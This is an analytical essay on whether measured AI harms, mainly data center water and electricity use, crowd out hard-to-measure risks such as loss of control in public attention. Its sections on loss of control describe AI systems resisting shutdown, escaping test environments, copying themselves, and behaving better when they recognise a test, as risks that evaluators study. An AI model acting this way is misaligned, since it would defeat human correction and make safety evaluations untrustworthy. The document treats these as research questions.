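# Do measurable AI harms crowd out hard-to-measure risks in public attention?

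## The claim and the four premises it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) causes several kinds of harm and may cause others, but only some have been measured. Utilities meter the electricity and water that go into data centers, which house the computers that run AI. Auditors compare a system's error rates across groups of people. No comparable figure exists for the risk that people will lose control of AI systems, or that AI will slowly concentrate power in a few hands. This difference has led to the claim that measured harms draw the attention of the public, lawmakers and researchers away from unmeasured risks.

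Events in 2026 show the contrast between measurable harms and hard-to-measure risks. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Thirst for Data* (2026) reports that Google's data centers in The Dalles, a drought-prone town in eastern Oregon, used roughly 550 million gallons of water in 2025, nearly 40% of the city's annual consumption. Residents of a town can vote on a problem like that. Nottingham, New Hampshire, voted 1,335 to 143 in September for a one-year moratorium on data centers, and Connecticut Public's *Nottingham voters overwhelmingly approve moratorium on data centers* (2026) quotes an ordinance that lists the regional watershed among the things it should protect. Voters can also set a numerical limit, as those in Trenton, Ohio, did in November when they limited new data centers to 25 megawatts of electrical power by a margin of 80 to 20 (Knobel, 2026, *Trenton voters approve Issue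 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*). They cannot vote to keep the probability of losing control of AI below 1%, because no utility, laboratory or government can measure whether the probability has passed that mark.

### Terms

A *measured harm* is one that has an accepted counting procedure and regularly published figures. A *hard-to-measure risk* is a possible harm that lacks at least one of three things: an agreed unit, a record of past cases to count, or a clear way to trace it to a cause. How bad or likely a harm is doesn't affect which category it belongs to, and neither does whether it is present or future. For example, AI may already be eroding privacy, which has no agreed unit, while energy agencies publish forecasts of data centers' electricity demand years ahead.

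*Loss of control* means a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) lays out the usual reasoning behind the fear. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want a system to do, much as King Midas asked for a golden touch and then could not eat. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to keep running, gather resources and preserve the goal itself, since each of these helps it succeed (the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence). A system that can improve its own intelligence might do so repeatedly until it far surpasses people. When people notice that it is doing something they did not intend, and try to shut it down or change its goals, it resists, and by then it plans and persuades better than they do. Swoboda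 and colleagues discuss this chain as a route to human extinction, but the definition here also covers a system that nobody can stop and that kills nobody.

People do attach probabilities to this chain, but these are judgments rather than measurements. The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, accepts that such probabilities are often imprecise and contested, and that risk managers must extract them from experts' qualitative assessments. An example Price uses for another purpose shows how far these assessments can diverge. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told investigators that they had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand even though both groups knew the shuttle well, and no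 one has comparable experience of AI systems escaping human control.

*Attention* means the time, coverage, money or staff that people give to a problem. *Worry* is how much they fear it. People don't always give the most attention to what worries them most. A resident of The Dalles, for example, might lie awake over loss of control and still spend every free evening on the water supply. Worry also has no obvious limit, since a person can come to fear one thing more without fearing another less, whereas the time a person can give to problems is limited.

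*Crowding out* happens when one problem gains attention by causing another to lose it. A problem can get far more attention than another without crowding it out. Suppose a newspaper runs 100 stories about AI in a month: 20 on data centers' water use, 10 on loss of control and 70 on everything else. Then a water district releases new figures, and the paper doubles its water coverage. This could affect the rest of its AI coverage in several ways.

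| | Water | Loss of control | Other AI stories | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the figures | 20 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
| The paper adds pages | 40 | 10 | 70 | 120 |
| Other AI stories give way | 40 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
| Loss of control also gives way | 40 | 2 | 58 | 100 |

Water ranks above loss of control in every row, including the one before the figures came out. It crowds out loss of control only in the last row, and only if the water figures caused the drop. If the eight stories disappeared because an international summit on AI safety had ended, the water figures did not displace them. When the newspaper adds pages, loss of control falls from 10% of the coverage to about 8%, but readers get as many stories about it as before, so looking only at shares would wrongly suggest a loss. Crowding out can also happen while coverage grows. If coverage of loss of control rose from 10 stories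 to 15 but would have reached 25 without the news about water, that news still crowded it out.

### The four premises

The full claim is that measured AI harms crowd out hard-to-measure risks and that this is a mistake. It needs four premises.

1. A harm with a number attracts more attention than an equally serious harm without one.
2. Attention that one problem gains, other problems lose.
3. This has happened with AI: measured harms have taken attention from hard-to-measure risks, and their numbers helped them do it.
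4. The result is a worse use of effort than some feasible alternative.

Premise 1, that numbers attract attention, would fail if people gave a harm the same attention with or without a figure attached. An experimenter can test this by describing one harm both ways. Real cases are harder to interpret because harms with numbers tend to have other features that attract attention. Whalen (2026), in *Voters across the country reject data centers*, lists energy costs, pollution, water use, noise and the conversion of farmland as activists' objections to data centers. Noise bothers neighbors even without statistics. The 25-megawatt figure in Trenton's measure may only be how a drafter wrote down an objection that residents already had. Outside an experiment, the condition "equally serious" is also hard to check, because one of the two harms has no measure of its seriousness.

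The second premise is that one problem's gain in attention is another's loss. In its strict form, total attention is fixed. In its loose form, the total can grow, but too slowly to cover every gain. Both forms would fail if attention to different problems commonly rose together, or if interest in one problem led people to another. Brauner and Chan argued for a similar link in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* in August 2023, saying that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction threats. To the extent that they are right, time spent on one kind of problem is partly spent on the other as well. Price also asks why people should not care about both, but grants that limited time and money force choices.

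Evidence against premise 3, the historical one, would be a record in which attention to loss of control held steady or grew while attention to water and electricity rose, with no sign that attention to loss of control would otherwise have grown faster. A fall in attention to loss of control would not be enough to establish the premise, because some third subject could have taken the attention, or data centers could have taken it for reasons unrelated to their measured water use. Many of the available records are too coarse to separate these possibilities. In a November 2026 NBC exit poll that Whalen cites, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of AI would both be counted in that 56%.

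Premise 4 is a judgment about value, and it could be wrong in two ways. The measured harms may deserve the effort because they are certain, present and within people's power to reduce. Or there may have been no better use for the effort, since a Nottingham resident who skips a zoning meeting would not spend that time on research into controlling AI. Price's principle that the more disastrous a potential failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it seems to favor the premise. For a technology that might threaten the species, Price takes the safety record of commercial aviation, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk. This is a good argument against ignoring loss of control, but premise 4 depends on how many of the next hundred researchers, or hours of legislative hearings, should go to loss of control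 and how many to water, which the argument does not settle.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. If attention is not scarce, hard-to-measure risks may still get too little of it, but persuading people to care less about AI's water use would not draw more attention to those risks. If the present division of effort is about right, crowding out may be real without being a problem.

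### Whose attention

An *agenda* is the short list of problems a group is dealing with at a given time. At least five agendas matter for AI, and each depends on a different resource. Campaign groups have staff hours and donors' money. The press has reporters and, in print, a fixed number of pages. Members of the public have whatever time is left after work and family. Lawmakers have hearings, floor time and aides. Governments, foundations and companies have budgets, which are more or less fixed within a year but can change from year to year.

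The idea that one problem gains only if another loses is most plausible where the resource they share cannot grow quickly. A legislative session has limited time, and a news website can add articles faster than it can hire experienced reporters. But a campaign group that takes up data centers may attract donors who would not have funded its other work, so the new work may take little away from the old.

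For this reason, a finding about one agenda need not apply to another. In Boulder City, Nevada, nearly 71% of voters rejected a ballot question that would have allowed data centers on city-owned land, but on the same day the town comfortably re-elected a mayor who had been open to having one (Heath, 2026, *Did anger over data centers lead to Nevada's blue tsunami?*). If voters can separate a ballot question from the choice of a mayor, then evidence that local campaigners have turned to water and power is weak evidence about Congress, and weaker still about what AI companies pay their safety researchers to study.

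### The reverse claim of 2023

The *distraction hypothesis* is the opposite claim, that talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from the harms AI is already doing. It became prominent in 2023. That March, Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a temporary halt to AI development, and in May the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said he was leaving Google so that he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. Later that month, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) replied in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that AI's risks were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". One of their examples was the water used to cool data centers, for which they gave an estimate of 360,000 gallons a day at a medium-sized center. They added that nobody could be sure of the size of AI's environmental impact because the necessary data was not public.

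At the end of May, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) challenged a public statement about extinction signed by researchers and industry leaders. The essay argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and compared AI extinction with the pandemic and the nuclear danger from the war in Ukraine. It also argued that if the signatories really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centers at once.

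The best-known statement came that summer in a Nature editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine spurs nations to compete, which helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. It also argued that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation and leaves other communities out. Hype and exclusion could do damage even if public attention were unlimited, but the charge that doomsday talk distracts from present risks depends on attention being scarce.

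Swoboda and colleagues found a similar gap when they rebuilt the argument step by step. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects: more hype and investment, policy debates dominated by technology executives who advocate self-regulation, public discussion that companies steer toward future risks, and legislative proposals about AI systems that do not yet exist. These effects are supposed to show that the talk distracts from real harms. On investment, they note that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but see no evidence that the talk caused the increase. The arrival of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Even if the talk had brought in the money, they add, the money could pay for work on both current and future problems.

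The distraction hypothesis, which researchers have since tested in experiments, therefore shares premise 2 with the claim that measured harms crowd out the rest. Evidence that attention is not scarce would weaken both, and it would be inconsistent to assume scarcity for one and deny it for the other. They differ on what gives a problem its advantage, which is drama under the distraction hypothesis and a number under the crowding-out claim. Both could be right about different agendas. Extinction might have displaced algorithmic bias at an international summit in 2023, and water use might have displaced loss of control at a town meeting in 2026.

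The two claims also divide the field differently. Critics of doomsday talk want attention for present harms, not all of which have been quantified. Swoboda and colleagues report that Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch named misinformation, biased training data and outputs, and the erosion of privacy. Auditors can measure some forms of bias. The erosion of privacy is a present harm that is hard to measure, so it could lose attention both to extinction risk and to measurable harms such as water use.

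## What makes an AI harm measurable

Measuring a harm requires an agreed unit, a record of past cases and a traceable cause. It also requires a *counting procedure*, a set of rules that would lead two careful people to about the same total, and a *baseline* to compare that total with, such as last year's level or the level without AI. The past cases also have to be frequent, because one or two events are too few to estimate a rate.

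| | Electricity | Water | Biased error rates | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Yes | Yes | Partly, since several rates compete | No |
| Counting procedure | Yes for a building, disputed for a chatbot answer | Yes for a building, disputed for a chatbot answer | Yes, where outcomes are on record | Only for components |
| Baseline | Yes | Partly, since it depends on local supply | Yes, another group's rate | No |
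| Frequent cases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Traceable cause | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Only in trials |

AI's electricity and water use is easy to measure partly because utilities were already metering both for billing, long before anyone wanted to study AI. Banks and courts likewise already kept records of who repaid a loan or committed another crime. Businesses have had no similar reason to collect data on loss of control over AI.

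A harm can be easy to count without being well measured, and neither property makes it important. In the book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a proposed Google data center near Santiago, Chile, could need more than 1,000 times as much water as the local population. Water is easy to count, but Molly Taft wrote in WIRED in December 2025 that the figure appears to have been about 1,000 times too high because of a mix-up over units. The corrected amount, roughly what the residents used, could still matter a great deal in a country near its 15th straight year of drought. By contrast, Google's engineers have carefully measured the electricity behind a chatbot answer, and the amount is small, enough to run a television for less than nine seconds.

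### Electricity

UNU-INWEH's *UN Scientists* (2026), a release from the United Nations University's water institute, puts the electricity use of the world's data centers at 448 terawatt-hours in 2025, which would rank them between France and Saudi Arabia if they were a country. The institute expects 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These totals cover all data center activity, including video streaming and email. According to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian, AI accounted for only about 20% of the electricity in 2025, so even electricity use can't be traced perfectly to AI.

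People disagree more about how much electricity a single prompt (one question or instruction to a chatbot) uses. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, metered the machines that run Google's Gemini chatbot and divided their consumption by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours. Specialized AI chips accounted for 0.14 of that, and the ordinary processors and memory beside them for 0.06. Machines kept idle for busy moments accounted for 0.02, and overhead such as cooling and power conversion for another 0.02. When the researchers counted only the AI chips in the most efficient data centers, as in a typical laboratory benchmark, the figure was 0.10 watt-hours.

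Only seven of the 132 published estimates in the *TokWatt* (2026) database cover all four of these components. Five were published without specifying which components they cover, including the 0.34 watt-hours that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave in 2025 for an average ChatGPT query. None of the per-task estimates includes the energy needed to build the hardware. Independent researchers can do little to supply the missing figures for commercial chatbots, because few companies publish energy data. Earth911's *Your AI Carbon Footprint* lists OpenAI and Google as the only two that have disclosed electricity use per query.

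The prompt is also becoming a worse unit for measuring energy use. People increasingly hand AI agents whole jobs, and an agent may call the model dozens of times, run other programs and reread its earlier work before it finishes. *TokWatt* estimates that one delegated task uses about 150 watt-hours, with a range of 60 to 290, which is about 600 times as much as Google's median prompt. The estimate is rough because it draws on only two people's usage logs. Measuring energy per token (a short chunk of text) doesn't solve the problem either. In *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), an agent working through tasks one after another used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded server answering many requests at once.

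### Half a liter or five drops

The best-known figure for AI's water use is half a liter for every 20 to 50 questions to ChatGPT, which implies 10 to 25 milliliters per question. It comes from a study at the University of California, Riverside, which the university announced in April 2023 (Danelski, 2023, *AI programs consume large volumes of scarce water*). The revised paper, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), now gives half a liter for 10 to 50 medium-length responses, depending on when and where the model runs.

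Nobody metered the water behind those responses. Li and colleagues calculated it:

water per request = *e* × (*w* + *PUE* × *v*)

Here *e* is the electricity that the servers use for one request. The water that evaporates in cooling the data center, per kilowatt-hour, is *w*, and the water that evaporates at the power plants supplying it is *v*. *PUE* is the data center's total electricity use divided by its servers' use. For *e* the researchers assumed 4 watt-hours, drawing on OpenAI's own rough estimate for GPT-3, the model whose successors powered ChatGPT. With averages for Microsoft's US data centers, the calculation is

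0.004 × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14) ≈ 0.0169 liters,

or 16.9 milliliters. Of this, 2.2 milliliters evaporate at the data center and 14.7 at power plants. The total ranges from about 7 milliliters in Ireland to nearly 48 in Washington state.

Elsworth and colleagues also multiplied electricity by a water rate, but they started from metered electricity and left out the water used by power plants. They took the prompt's 0.24 watt-hours, subtracted the overhead, and multiplied the rest by the 1.15 liters per kilowatt-hour that Google's data centers evaporate on average. The result is 0.26 milliliters, or five drops.

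The 2023 range of 10 to 25 milliliters is roughly 40 to 100 times Google's figure of 0.26 milliliters. The US average of 16.9 milliliters is 65 times Google's figure because Li and colleagues assumed about 17 times as much electricity per request and, by including power plants, counted about four times as much water per kilowatt-hour. If Google had included power plants at the same US rate, its figure would have risen from five drops to about 1 milliliter, or 20 drops.

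The remaining factor of 17 may be mostly a real improvement. Elsworth and colleagues report that electricity use per median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. This implies about 8 watt-hours in 2024, twice what Li and colleagues assumed for GPT-3, so their estimate was not absurd for its time. Google's engineers chose the median because a few very demanding prompts pull up the average. The median describes a typical prompt well, but multiplying it by the number of prompts will probably give too low a total.

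According to Digital Watch's *Google claims Gemini uses less water and energy per text prompt*, Shaolei Ren, a co-author of the Riverside study, complained that Google had compared its own on-site figure with the study's highest total, which includes water used by power plants. The objection is fair, because Elsworth and colleagues do contrast their 0.26 milliliters with an earlier estimate of 50. Whether to count power plants at all is a separate dispute. Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, told WIRED that they probably don't belong in the count, because people rarely include such water for other industries. A comparison between AI and another industry should follow Koomey and use the same boundary for both, but an estimate of how much less water would evaporate if people used less AI should include the power plants.

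On its current sustainability page, *Innovating across our operations and supply chain*, Google still relies on the May 2025 analysis of electricity per prompt and warns that the result can change with new models and habits. *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) repeated Google's number in its headline in November 2026. UNU-INWEH produced newer estimates in June 2026, and *AI data centres' electricity use nears country-scale levels, finds report* (Chua, 2026) gives the institute's figure for an average text prompt as 0.42 watt-hours.

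The institute calculated that an AI-generated image uses 29 milliliters of water, but The Free Press Journal's *AI Could Use Water Equal To 1.3 Billion People By 2030* soon reported this as the amount used by a text prompt. The same article reports that 2.5 billion prompts a day use 3.8 billion liters a year, or about 4 milliliters each. At 29 milliliters each, the yearly total would be about 26 billion liters.

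| | Electricity | Water counted per kilowatt-hour | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 request, US average | 4 Wh | 4.2 liters (cooling and power plants) | 16.9 ml |
| Median Gemini prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | 1.1 liters (cooling only) | 0.26 ml |
| The same Gemini prompt with US power plants added | 0.24 Wh | 4.2 liters | 1.0 ml |
| Average ChatGPT prompt, UN estimate | 0.42 Wh | about 10 liters (world average) | about 4 ml |

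The dispute hardly matters for one person's choices. According to Taft, producing a single burger takes more than 400 gallons of water. That equals about 60,000 chatbot questions at 25 milliliters each, or nearly 6 million at Google's figure. The comparison slightly overstates the burger's impact, because most of agriculture's water footprint is moisture that plants draw from the soil, while most of AI's, as Li and colleagues point out, comes from rivers, lakes and groundwater that people could use directly. Even after a large correction for this, a burger would take far more water than a chatbot question.

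The small figure per prompt can also add up to a large and growing total. Google's water consumption rose 34% in 2025 to 10.9 billion gallons, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026), and data centers accounted for most of the increase.

### One basin on a hot day

People who live near a proposed data center usually want to know whether their water system can supply it during a heat wave. Figures like half a liter or five drops can't tell them, and neither could a correct national total. A water utility has to build its pipes, pumps and treatment plants for the day of highest demand, and many data centers evaporate little water in cool weather and a great deal in hot weather. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* that a data center's peak daily water use is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times.

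A Microsoft site in Wisconsin is an extreme case of the gap between average and peak water use. According to *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), the site uses an average of only 23,000 gallons a day, but the company requested capacity for 700,000. Han and colleagues cite a federal survey in which water systems serving 3,301 to 10,000 people had an average of 680,000 gallons a day to spare. In a system that size, the site's average use would take about 3% of the spare capacity, and its peak would take all of it. The survey is from 2006, the most recent available, though Han and colleagues think conditions now are similar or worse. In Newton County, Georgia, where a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, a representative of the water authority said, "we just don't have the water".

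Nationally, the same industry's water use looks modest. Han and colleagues project that in 2030 data centers will withdraw 0.6 to 1.1% of the water that US public systems take in over a year. But the percentage depends on whether "use" means *withdrawal*, which is all the water a user takes, or *consumption*, which is the part that evaporates or otherwise doesn't return. Data centers evaporate about 75% of what they withdraw, compared with about 12% for other customers, so their projected share of consumption is 4 to 7%.

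The same amount of water use does more harm in some places than in others. According to *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026), the American West and Southwest have about 20% of the country's servers but about 70% of the industry's scarcity footprint, a measure that gives more weight to water where it is scarce. Cooling technology also matters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) points out that two data centers running the same AI workload can have very different water footprints. An operator can stop using evaporative cooling, but Han and colleagues cite company disclosures in which water-cooled sites use 25 to 35% less electricity. A company that reports only its water use can therefore improve its record while putting more strain on the power grid.

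The local numbers that would settle such questions are often missing. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* notes that fewer than a third of operators track how much water they use per unit of computing energy, and Han and colleagues add that operators rarely disclose peak demand. Even a harm that can be metered isn't measured publicly until someone publishes the readings, and some readings are withheld deliberately. WIRED recounts how an Oregon city fought a newspaper in court for months in 2022 to withhold a Google data center's water use as a trade secret.

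### When fairness metrics conflict

Biased error rates pose a different problem. Auditors have plenty of cases and know how to count them, but they have several reasonable units that can give opposite verdicts. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that a tool US courts used to predict reoffending wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. The tool's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending in both groups. Both statements could be true, and in 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published an identity that explains why:

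FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a bank uses AI to flag loan applicants who are likely to default.

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of a group that would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of defaulters whom the system misses.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would repay but whom the system flags anyway.

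The identity follows from counting. In a group of *N* people, the system correctly flags *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR) defaulters. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying these two numbers gives the number of people wrongly flagged, and dividing that by the *N* × (1 − *p*) people who would repay gives the false positive rate.

For two groups of 300 applicants each, the system could have the same positive predictive value (0.6) and the same false negative rate (0.3), even though the base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B.

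| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 150 | 60 |
| Correctly flagged | 105 | 42 |
| Wrongly flagged | 70 | 28 |
| Would repay | 150 | 240 |
| False positive rate | 70/150 ≈ 0.47 | 28/240 ≈ 0.12 |

In both groups, a flagged applicant has a 60% chance of defaulting, but a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. The bank could lower group A's false positive rate to match group B's while still catching 70% of defaulters, but by the identity, the PPV in group A would have to rise to about 0.86. A flagged applicant would then have about an 86% chance of defaulting in group A, compared with 60% in group B. As long as the base rates differ and the system flags some reliable borrowers, the false positive rates must differ if PPV and FNR are equal across groups.

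More data will not resolve this, because every number in the example is already exact. People have to decide whether it matters more that a flag means the same thing for everyone or that reliable borrowers all face the same risk of being wrongly flagged. Lawmakers who require bias audits make part of that decision when they choose which rates auditors must report.

The base rate may also be a poor measure of what people care about, because courts know who was arrested again, not who committed another crime. If police patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will have a higher recorded base rate for the same behavior, and that error will affect every rate in the audit.

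### Parts of loss of control

Evaluators can measure some steps toward loss of control. They can ask an AI system to copy itself to another computer or escape a sealed test environment, and count its successes in 100 attempts. They can also stage a trial in which the system learns that its operators are about to shut it down, and count how often it interferes. In these trials, the unit is clear, cases are plentiful and the cause is known. But it is hard to estimate from these counts the probability that people will actually lose control.

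One obstacle is scale. If a system behaves well in all of 3,000 independent trials, an evaluator can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. This follows from a standard rule of thumb, which divides 3 by the number of trials when none of them fail. UNU-INWEH estimates that people send ChatGPT about 2.5 billion prompts a day. Very few of these give the system any opportunity to act against its users, but if one in 10,000 did, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still mean 250 failures a day.

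The calculation also assumes that trials resemble real use. A system that recognizes a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, and the evaluator's count would then describe only its behavior in tests. Developers also keep replacing their models, whereas a drug changes far less between the clinical trial and the pharmacy. A long clean record for one model may therefore be weak evidence about its successor.

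Later steps cannot be tested directly. Whether people could stop a system that had spread across many computers would depend on how fast they noticed, who had authority to act, and what else relied on the same machines. Evaluators can rehearse parts of this, but they cannot run the real event 1,000 times and count the failures. They also cannot multiply the probabilities of the separate steps as if they were independent, because a system capable enough to escape is probably also better at avoiding shutdown.

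The absence of past disasters is weak evidence too. If the chance of a catastrophic loss of control were a steady 1% a year, there would be a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. At 5% a year, the chance would still be about 60%. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which of the two rates was right. AI is also changing quickly, so the risk is unlikely to hold steady for a decade. Aviation's accident rate, by contrast, comes from a long record of flights on broadly similar aircraft.

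### Jobs, persuasion and power

Job losses from AI are poorly measured, even though statistical agencies publish employment figures every month, because there is no baseline showing what employment would be without AI. Imagine a company that buys a chatbot, loses a tenth of its sales in a recession and cuts 200 of its 1,000 customer service workers. AI could account for anywhere from none to all of those 200 cuts. The company's own explanation is not a reliable guide, because its managers might rather talk about new technology than falling sales. And if a company stops hiring junior staff instead of cutting jobs, there is no layoff to record.

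Researchers can measure persuasion better in an experiment than in everyday life. They can randomly assign people to talk with a chatbot or not, ask both groups to rate a policy from 0 to 100, and attribute the difference to the conversation. The ratings provide a unit, and the group that didn't talk with the chatbot provides a baseline. Outside the experiment, researchers have no unexposed comparison group, because people encounter AI-written arguments in many places and often don't recognize them. The ratings also don't capture what makes persuasion harmful, since a ten-point shift counts the same whether a true fact or a lie caused it.

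Concentration of power can be measured in many ways, but only by proxy. UNU-INWEH reports that only 32 countries host data centers specialized for AI, and that the United States and China have more than 90% of the world's AI-specialized cloud capacity. Economists can also measure the concentration of a market by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. Four equal companies score 4 × 25² = 2,500, and if two of them merge, the score rises to 3,750. Capacity and market share may well be sources of power, but power also includes the ability to ignore a court, decide what officials read or make a government afraid to switch suppliers. A government could come to depend on one of the four companies' AI for drafting laws, and the score would stay at 2,500 as long as market shares did not change.

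## Why numbers carry extra weight with people and institutions

According to premise 1, a harm with a number attracts more attention than an equally serious harm without one. The most direct laboratory evidence comes from Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024), in *Does counting change what counts?* They ran 21 experiments with over 23,000 participants and registered their predictions and analyses in advance. In most of the experiments, people chose between two options, each better on one attribute and worse on another. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number, and showed the other in words, symbols or a bar graph. Both versions contained the same information, so people should have chosen the same way in both.

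Chang and colleagues use the term *quantification fixation* for the tendency to favor the option that does better on whichever attribute is shown as a number. In one experiment, participants chose between two imaginary hotels, Milton, which cost $100 a night and had three stars, and Luxe, which cost $400 and had five. When participants saw the price as a number and the rating as a row of stars, 33.0% chose Luxe. When they saw the rating as a number and the price as a row of cash symbols, 51.6% did.

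The table gives the share of participants who chose one of the two options in several of the experiments.

| Option | When its stronger attribute was a number | When its weaker attribute was a number |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel with the better rating | 51.6% | 33.0% |
| Intern with the better management grade | 83.8% | 68.9% |
| Conference site with better connections | 78.0% | 60.8% |
| Employee more likely to advance | 44.2% | 21.8% |
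| Charity with better finances (in person) | 56.7% | 41.4% |
| Charity with better finances (national sample) | 56.0% | 25.9% |
| Park with greater community benefit | 84.1% | 75.0% |

In two other versions of the employee promotion experiment, 27.9% of participants chose the employee more likely to advance when both attributes were given as numbers, and 32.7% did when both were given in words. That difference could be due to chance. Choices shifted clearly only when one attribute had a number and the other did not. A debate that compares gallons of water with an unmeasured risk also has a number on only one side.

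Chang and colleagues think the main reason is that numbers are easier to compare. It is easy to see that $400 is $300 more than $100, but harder to judge the gap between "likely" and "highly likely." They tested this by asking participants which of two parks a city should build, one with more benefit to the community and the other more efficient. Some participants saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, and others saw the same scores written as 51/68 and 23/92. The simple scores produced the usual quantification fixation, but the awkward ones did not. With the awkward scores, participants chose the park with greater benefit slightly less often when benefit was the attribute given as a number (72.7% against 78.4%).

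The effect was larger among people who felt more comfortable with numbers. In the national sample, each point on a six-point scale of comfort widened the gap between the two versions by about 10 percentage points. Scores on a short math test made no detectable difference. If the same is true of officials, those most at ease with numbers may be the most inclined to overweight them, but the participants were ordinary adults choosing where the researchers would donate $1.

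The researchers also tested other explanations. People don't seem to take a number as a hint that an attribute matters, because participants choosing a restaurant were about as likely to call cost more important than travel time whichever of the two was given as a number. Precision doesn't seem to be the reason either, since a price range of $25 to $45 had about the same effect as a single price of $35. A rough estimate of a harm may therefore get most of the extra weight that an exact one would.

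The effect can cost people money. In one experiment, participants hired a real worker and earned a bonus for each trivia question the worker answered correctly. They could see each candidate's scores in a math game and a game about angles, and the math score was the better guide to trivia performance. Participants earned 6% less when the angles score was the one shown as a number. Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. The researchers advertised on Facebook and Instagram for people to vote on a $1,000 donation. They hoped for 1,000 participants but got 236. The result was in the same direction, but the gap of about 13 percentage points could plausibly have been due to chance.

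### Information that nobody has

Participants in these experiments could convert the picture or phrase back into a number. In the promotion experiment, the researchers even told them that "almost certain" meant 95%. Nobody can supply such a conversion for loss of control, which might put it at a greater disadvantage than the experiments suggest, because people cannot compare a quantity that they cannot estimate even roughly. But without a number, people might also assume whatever they fear most. Chang and colleagues suspect that the effect could reverse when putting a number on something feels distasteful, as it can in moral choices, and human extinction may be such a case.

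Choosing also differs from paying attention. The researchers showed both attributes to every participant, so neither could go unnoticed. A legislative aide comparing a bill on data centers' water use with one on AI safety is in a similar position, but someone scrolling through the news has to notice a problem before weighing it against another.

A number doesn't always help a problem compete for attention, either. It helps an option that scores well on the attribute being measured, and by the same logic it should help a harm only if the harm looks large. Google's figure of five drops of water per prompt probably makes most readers less concerned about AI's water use. Premise 1 is therefore too broad.

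Campaigners can also put a number on something that nobody has measured. Chicago Booth's *To Sway Someone's Decision, Use Numbers* advises people who cannot quantify one side of a choice to stress how large it is. A campaigner can go further and quote an expert who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. The form of the information made the difference in the experiments, so a guessed percentage might sway an audience about as much as a measured one. The guess would be less useful to an official who has to defend the figure in court.

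### Rokia and the nuclear plant

Other psychologists have found that numbers can fail to move people. In a 2007 study, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid participants $5 and invited them to give some of it to Save the Children. Those who read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave an average of $2.38. Those who read statistics about hunger among millions of people gave $1.14. Those who read both gave $1.43, so the numbers seem to have weakened the story's effect.

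Chang and colleagues mention this research as a reason to expect the opposite of what they found. The results probably differ more because of the alternative to the number than because numbers help people compare options while stories make them care about one. Comparison can't be the full explanation, because quantification fixation also appeared when participants saw a single hotel and decided whether to book it. The alternative in that experiment was a row of symbols, which doesn't stir emotion. A number can outweigh symbols or a bar graph much more easily than it can outweigh Rokia's story.

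Some AI harms have an identifiable victim. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters in 2020 after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. A reader can picture that without knowing the system's error rate. A family whose well runs dry near a data center would make a similar story. Loss of control over AI has neither a victim like this nor a measurement, so people who warn about it have to rely on arguments, test results and fiction.

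But people can fear something that has neither. In surveys that Slovic and other psychologists began in the 1970s, Americans ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, both put nuclear power first, while a panel of risk experts put it 20th. Yet both lay groups also estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths in an average year, so they had not ranked it first simply because they overestimated the death toll.

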